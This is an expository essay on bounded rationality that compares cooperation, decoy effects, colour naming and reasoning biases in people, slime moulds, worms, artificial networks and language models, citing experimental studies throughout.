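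These resilient cooperators can explain why the others stopped moving their thresholds. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a selfish player should cooperate for a while if the partner may be someone who rewards cooperation. In Mao and colleagues' game, players scored 5 points each when both cooperated and 3 each when both defected, while a lone defector scored 7 and the partner 1. If 40% of partners never defect first and the rest defect from round 7, a selfish player who defects from round 6 scores 19 points in the last five rounds. One who waits until round 10 to defect, unless the partner defects first, scores 27 with a resilient cooperator and 15 with anyone else, an average of 19.8. A selfish player then has no reason to defect as early as round 6.

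A limit on memory doesn't fit this behaviour. Such a limit would sustain cooperation by stopping players from recognising the last rounds, but people clearly recognised them, since cooperation fell sharply towards the end of each game and jumped back up at the start of the next. Reputation fits the behaviour of the majority, who cooperated while it benefited them, but doesn't explain the resilient minority, who may have been following a norm of fairness or cared about their partners.

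### How language models play

Language models provide a cleaner test, because an experimenter can put the whole history and the number of rounds in the prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models this way. In ten-round games of cooperation, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, when people usually cooperate 10–20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

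Gemini's switch to defection in the last round is the best response to tit for tat, and it is the same plan that an automaton with 99 states could not carry out. It takes only one step of backward induction, whereas a player who carried the argument through would defect from the start. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as a goal in itself, and their written reasoning in the last round mentioned fairness, but they may just not have been inclined to apply backward induction. These figures combine several games with a similar conflict of interest, and each of the most capable models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

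Smaller models may have real difficulty working backwards from the end of a game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the smaller models played the same way whether or not the game had a known end. A larger model played differently depending on the kind of ending, but no model defected specifically in the last round. The paper concludes that the larger model recalls a strategy that suits the type of game and does not work backwards from the end.

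Some reports of cooperative models aren't evidence about backward induction, because the models didn't know when the game would end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89–95% of the time over 15 rounds. The paper's first version compared this with constant defection, but the second withdrew the comparison because the prompts had never mentioned the number of rounds. A random ending can still be informative if models know the odds. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an OpenAI model always cooperated when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. On average, only a third of a round remained after the current one, so fear of later punishment gave the model little reason to cooperate.

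Among Affonso's models, a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. If a shared computational bound were responsible, we would expect cooperation to move in the same direction as each developer's models became more capable. Norms or habits learned in training fit these differences better, although we can't tell from Affonso's data which part of the training produced them.

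Halpern and Pass proposed testing the memory explanation directly by showing players a counter of the rounds remaining and seeing whether they play differently. The counter should make little difference in a ten-round game, because people already know when the end is coming. A game of several hundred rounds would be a better test, since most people would lose track without a counter.

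## Do people, simple organisms and AI systems show the same regularities for the same reason?

Two agents may behave alike because they share a computational bound, because they want the same things, or because one learned from the other. These explanations are hard to separate in language models, which learn from text that people wrote, so it helps to begin with agents that never learned from people.

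### A slime mould and a third food

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested whether adding a third food changes slime moulds' preference between two others. Slime moulds eat oatmeal and avoid bright light, which damages them. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, one food contained 3% oatmeal and lay in the dark, while the other contained 5% and was brightly lit. The slime moulds chose each about equally often. Latty and Beekman then added a food with 1% oatmeal, also in the dark. Few slime moulds chose it, but about 80% now chose the 3% food and 20% the 5% food.

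The slime moulds violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option leave the odds between the first two unchanged. The new food was clearly worse than the 3% food, since both were in the dark and the new food had less oatmeal, but it was harder to compare with the lit food. People often react to such a decoy in the same way, and so do honeybees and hummingbirds.

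Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, attribute the shift to bounds on information and processing. To value each food independently of the others, an organism would need more or less complete information about its surroundings and the capacity to process it. Comparing the foods it has found requires much less of both. If this is right, decoys affect slime moulds and people for the same reason, even though slime moulds have no brain.

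The way slime moulds feed suggests a rival explanation. When part of the cell touches food, more fluid streams through the vein that leads there. The vein thickens, which lets still more fluid through, while other veins shrink. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) attributes the odd choices to this feedback. Once one vein is well established, a vein to a better food is unlikely to catch up, and chance events early on matter more when there are more foods. Here too the organism lacks the means to weigh everything at once, but the particular mistake comes from a feeding mechanism that people don't have.

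The shift might not be a mistake. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that a forager that maximises its rate of food gain can violate the same condition, because the options it sees now also indicate what it can eat later. Suppose a bird has ten minutes before dark. It can open a nut worth 10, which takes all ten minutes, or eat a seed worth 4, which takes two. It should take the nut. Now add a heap of poorer seeds, each worth 2 and also taking two minutes to eat. The bird can eat the good seed and four poor ones, for a total of 12, so it should leave the nut. An experimenter who recorded only its first choice would conclude that an irrelevant third option had reversed the bird's preference.

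Similarly, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, trace some apparent irrationality to changes in the animal's state, such as hunger. Slime moulds raise a further difficulty because they can eat from several places at once. When offered 11 diets, none of them ideal, slime moulds spread over several and came close to the right balance of protein and carbohydrate, according to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research. The review also notes that few studies offer slime moulds more than two options, so the evidence on decoys is limited.

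### When a worm ignores the decoy

Small nervous systems don't seem to make decoy effects unavoidable, since the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and usually doesn't show them. Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, put a few hundred worms at a time on a plate with two attractive odours and counted how many went to each. They then added a third odour at various strengths. In most combinations, the worms' preference between the first two didn't change.

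Worms' preference between two odours changed when a third odour acted on a neuron that also detected their favourite but not the runner-up. For example, worms prefer benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds, to pyrazine. Two neurons called AWC detect benzaldehyde, and a different pair detects pyrazine. A third odour that acts on one of the AWC neurons weakened this preference. Cohen and colleagues' explanation is that a neuron has a limited range of responses and scales down its response to one odour when it detects another, so the third odour reduces the signal for benzaldehyde but not for pyrazine.

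Cohen and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the mixture simply smelled bad, since worms liked the two odours together better than benzaldehyde alone. They also altered the circuit by using mutant worms with two copies of the sensitive AWC neuron, and weaker doses of the third odour were enough to reverse these worms' preference. This is good evidence that the wiring matters, but the test is imperfect because the mutants also find the third odour much more attractive.

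Experiments on worms suggest that a general shortage of computing power does not explain decoy effects. With the same 302 neurons, worms choose consistently among some odours and inconsistently among others, depending on which neurons the odours share. Studies of ants suggest the same conclusion. Beekman and Latty report that individual ants change their preferences when a decoy appears, while Nicolis and colleagues note that whole colonies of *Temnothorax* ants in some situations do not. Hemingway (2021) also lists decoy effects in frogs and fish, but adds that the conditions that produce them are still poorly understood.

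### Colour words without people

Artificial agents give a cleaner test, because an experimenter can build them without human data and change one limit at a time. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021), pairs of neural networks developed words for colours. The speaker network received one of 330 colours and sent one word from a vocabulary of 1,024. The listener network then had to pick which of two colours the speaker had received. The words had no meaning at the start, and the only training signal was whether the listener picked correctly.

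The networks could have given every colour its own word, but human languages don't, and neither did they. To compare the two, Chaabouni and colleagues measured vocabularies in bits. The complexity of a vocabulary is the information a word carries about what the speaker has in mind. It is zero if there is one word for everything, and at most 2 bits if there are four. Accuracy is the information the word gives the listener about the colour itself. A vocabulary is efficient if no other vocabulary of the same complexity is more accurate. The efficient ones minimise

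I(M;W) − β · I(U;W)

where I is mutual information, M is the speaker's meaning, W the word and U the colour. A larger β puts more weight on accuracy. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues had shown in 2018 that human colour vocabularies come close to this limit.

The networks' vocabularies came equally close to the limit. They were also simple, with complexities between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, which is within the human range. The limit alone doesn't explain their simplicity, since a vocabulary with hundreds of words can be efficient too. More words could still have made the networks more accurate. In one version of the game, the most successful pair of networks picked the right colour 98.8% of the time with a vocabulary of 2.68 bits. A vocabulary that Chaabouni and colleagues built by grouping similar colours was always right, but it needed 3.75 bits.

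Chaabouni and colleagues then loosened the limit on the channel by letting the speaker send blends of words during training instead of single words. The more continuous the messages became, the more complex the vocabularies grew, and at the loosest setting they were clearly less efficient. Larger speaker networks, by contrast, settled on simpler vocabularies. So the bound that matters here is the narrow channel between the agents, and extra computing power only helped the speaker use it more efficiently.

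This is some of the best evidence that very different agents can share a regularity because they share a bound. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) also got near-optimal colour vocabularies, using another kind of artificial agent and a different game, in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*. Both experiments did depend on people in one way, through human colour vision. Chaabouni and colleagues described the colours to the networks in coordinates designed to match human vision, so colours that look alike to us had similar coordinates.

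However, *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) shows that many efficient vocabularies don't look human at all, and that those in Chaabouni and colleagues' study also differ from human vocabularies. Agents developed more human-like vocabularies when they had to communicate and each generation also learned its words from the one before. A researcher who knew only the channel could therefore predict roughly how efficient a new language would be, but not whether it had a single word for both green and blue.

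### Models that learned from people

A language model learns to continue text as its writers would. If people who write about gambles prefer a sure gain, the most accurate continuation will express that preference. A perfect predictor with unlimited computing power would reproduce human errors more faithfully than a weak one, so a human-like error in a language model is no evidence of a human-like limit. Training can also teach a model to avoid these errors, because textbooks and papers describe the famous bias experiments along with the right answers. Most models are then trained further with rewards for answers people like.

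The early history of these models shows how misleading a resemblance can be. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, problems that invite a wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and takes 60 days to fill a cave, and the question is when the cave was half full. Many people answer 30 days, but the right answer is 59. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new versions because the original problems and their solutions were probably in the training data.

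People gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time. The smallest models rarely did, because they seldom understood the question. GPT-3-davinci-003, a later and larger model, gave it 80% of the time, but ChatGPT-3.5 gave it only 15% of the time and ChatGPT-4 never did. Without the two ChatGPT results, someone might have concluded that models acquire human shortcuts as they get larger.

The ChatGPT models did better partly because they usually wrote out their steps, which let them do more computation before answering. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its rate of tempting but wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. But ChatGPT-4 was still right 88% of the time when it had to answer immediately. With seven solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3-davinci-003 improved from 12% to 92% on problems like the bat-and-ball problem. It could evidently compute the answer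 all along, so its errors came mostly from what it had learned to do with such questions.

### Better beliefs, more human preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models from four developers a broader set of sixteen classic questions, 100 times each. Ten questions tested beliefs, such as whether a model takes account of sample size, and six tested preferences. In one of the preference questions, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for sure and an even chance of another $1,000. In the paired question, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure option in the first case and gamble in the second.

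Newer and larger models answered the belief questions more rationally, but they answered the preference questions less rationally and more like humans. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so for all ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and Claude 3 Opus to four, compared with one for the older Claude 2.

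A shared limit on computation can't easily explain both trends. It takes only two additions to see that the twin questions are equivalent, which is no harder than the belief questions these models got right. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve beliefs, but they didn't test this. The newer models also differ from the older ones in size, data and training method at once, and all twelve are now several generations old.

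The results of their forecasting task are more mixed. The models were given a graph of a series that drifts back towards its average, and predicted its next values. If the series keeps a fifth of each deviation from one step to the next and is now 50 above average, the best forecast for the next step is 10 above. People tend to forecast too high in this case, as if deviations lasted longer than they do, and so did the small models. The large models were about right for the next step but made the same error as people five steps ahead, where the calculation is longer, which looks more like a computational limit. But when Bini and colleagues described the process that generated the series, the large models' next-step forecasts became more biased, whereas describing it to people in the original experiment had not affected their forecasts.

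Bini and colleagues also gave the models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. Rational answers to three of the preference questions fell by about 29%. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, but it seems at least as likely that the summary led the models to imitate the human choices it described.

### The same choice for another reason

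Testing only whether a model makes the same choices as people can miss a difference in how it makes them. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested a recent theory of how context affects people. In this theory, a shopper sees jam as a luxury in a farm store and as a staple in a convenience store, because each setting resembles different past purchases. Once she sees it as a luxury, she pays more attention to quality and less to price.

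Sun and colleagues had twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between cheaper and better versions of 100 products. Some prompts suggested pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, and others suggested routine. Like people, every model chose the better version more often when the prompt suggested pleasure. On average, the models chose it more than twice as often.

The theory also predicts that such a prompt makes a buyer less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues tested this by slightly varying the prices and descriptions. Both shifts appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type, and neither appeared in 12%. Counting price and quality separately, 57% of the shifts were in the direction expected of people, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the models make a human-like choice without the change in attention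 that is supposed to produce it in people. However, Sun and colleagues did not give people the same questions, so the comparison is with the theory and earlier research on people.

If limited attention caused the models' sensitivity to context, more capable models should be less sensitive. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was about three times as sensitive as the 4-billion-parameter one. Written reasoning didn't reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen models and increased it in two. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may be inferring what the user wants. Somebody who mentions a treat probably wants the better jam, and an assistant with unlimited computing power should also infer that.

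In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve language models the third-option test that the slime moulds failed. The models chose between investments described by their average return and risk, and had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason in writing. All twelve were risk averse, and their rankings almost never formed a cycle. But adding an investment with a lower return and higher risk than both others changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other.

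Such a change is visible in choices only when the options are nearly equal. Suppose a decoy multiplies the odds of choosing an option by four. An even split becomes 80–20, as it did for Latty and Beekman's slime moulds, but an option chosen 1% of the time rises only to 4%. The slime moulds and models do agree, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause, since nearly anything that disturbs a comparison will tip a close choice.

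Buchanan and Foster also found that training can set a model's attitude to risk. They fine-tuned an open model towards several levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Its size and architecture stayed the same, so its computational bounds can't determine how much risk it accepts. Risk aversion in the other models also varied by developer, as cooperation did in Affonso's games.

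### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test is to change the bound and keep everything else fixed. If a shared bound causes a pattern, the pattern should weaken when the bound loosens. Chaabouni and colleagues did this with their channel, and Cohen and colleagues came close with their mutant worms. The test is harder to run on language models, because a larger model usually also has more training data and more human feedback, and a longer reasoning trace gives a model more room both to calculate and to recall what people have written about the problem.

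An experimenter can also remove the human data. This is why the Sokoban agent that learned to plan from rewards alone and the colour-naming networks are convincing. For the biases in Bini and colleagues' battery, one could train two copies of the same network, one on human text and the other on text by simulated writers who maximise expected utility. Both copies would have the same limits, so a bias that appeared only in the first would have come from the human text.

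Two agents may behave alike because the task rewards the same behaviour rather than because they share computational limits. For example, reasoning models may write more on problems that take people longer simply because those problems require more steps. To detect this, the experimenter has to change what the agents are rewarded for while keeping their limits fixed.

A theory gains the most support when it predicts a pattern that nobody has looked for. Sun and colleagues tested such a prediction on language models, and the theory failed, although the familiar prediction had succeeded. Rational inattention did better when Dean and Neligh found that adding an option made another option more popular. New patterns are also useful for testing language models because the training text can't describe the result. It may still contain the behaviour, if people have shown the pattern in their writing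 without anyone noticing.

### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

Predictions are also the main issue in a dispute about resource rationality. Critics object that researchers can explain any behaviour if they are free to choose how much effort thinking takes. For example, if a man always orders the second-cheapest wine, we can make his habit the best use of his limited resources by assuming that considering any other wine would take him enormous effort. We could do the same for the slime moulds by assuming whatever penalty for valuing foods separately produces an 80 to 20 split.

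Lieder and Griffiths accept that the assumed limits on thinking need independent support from what is already known about the mind, such as how long a mental step takes. Once these limits are fixed, the assumption that the mind makes the best use of its limited resources leaves the researcher few explanations to choose from.

This reply is good as long as the costs stay fixed. But Lieder and Griffiths's method allows researchers to revise the assumed limits when a prediction fails. The revised theory has then been fitted to the old data, so it needs to predict other behaviour with the same costs. Even a very flexible theory can be refuted if it holds the cost constant across decisions. If a person gets worse at the same task when the reward rises, Caplin and Dean's test rejects every possible information cost. The colour research does even better because it applies one formula to 108 languages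 and allows only β to vary, between 1 and 1.14.

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have raised a different problem. Finding the best use of limited resources is itself a computation, and it may be as intractable as the original problem. Suppose an animal can attend to 30 of 100 cues when it looks for food. It has about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> sets of cues to choose from. A billion animals that each tried a new set every year would need about 30 quadrillion years to try them all. Russell and Subramanian showed that a best program exists for any given machine, but not that anything can find it.

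Evolution also has a limited number of trials, so attributing the search to evolution doesn't solve the problem. It can find a good set of cues if each useful cue helps a little by itself, because animals can then acquire them one at a time. The lock with 12 dials is easy to open for the same reason if it clicks for each correct group. If the cues help only in certain combinations, evolution will probably settle on a set that is better than similar sets but far from the best.

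Lieder and Griffiths don't claim that people always make the best use of their resources, and researchers can still use that optimum as a benchmark. But a theory that assumes only fairly good use makes weaker predictions, because usually many programs are fairly good and only a few are best. Two agents with identical limits may behave differently because they had different starting points or learned in a different order.
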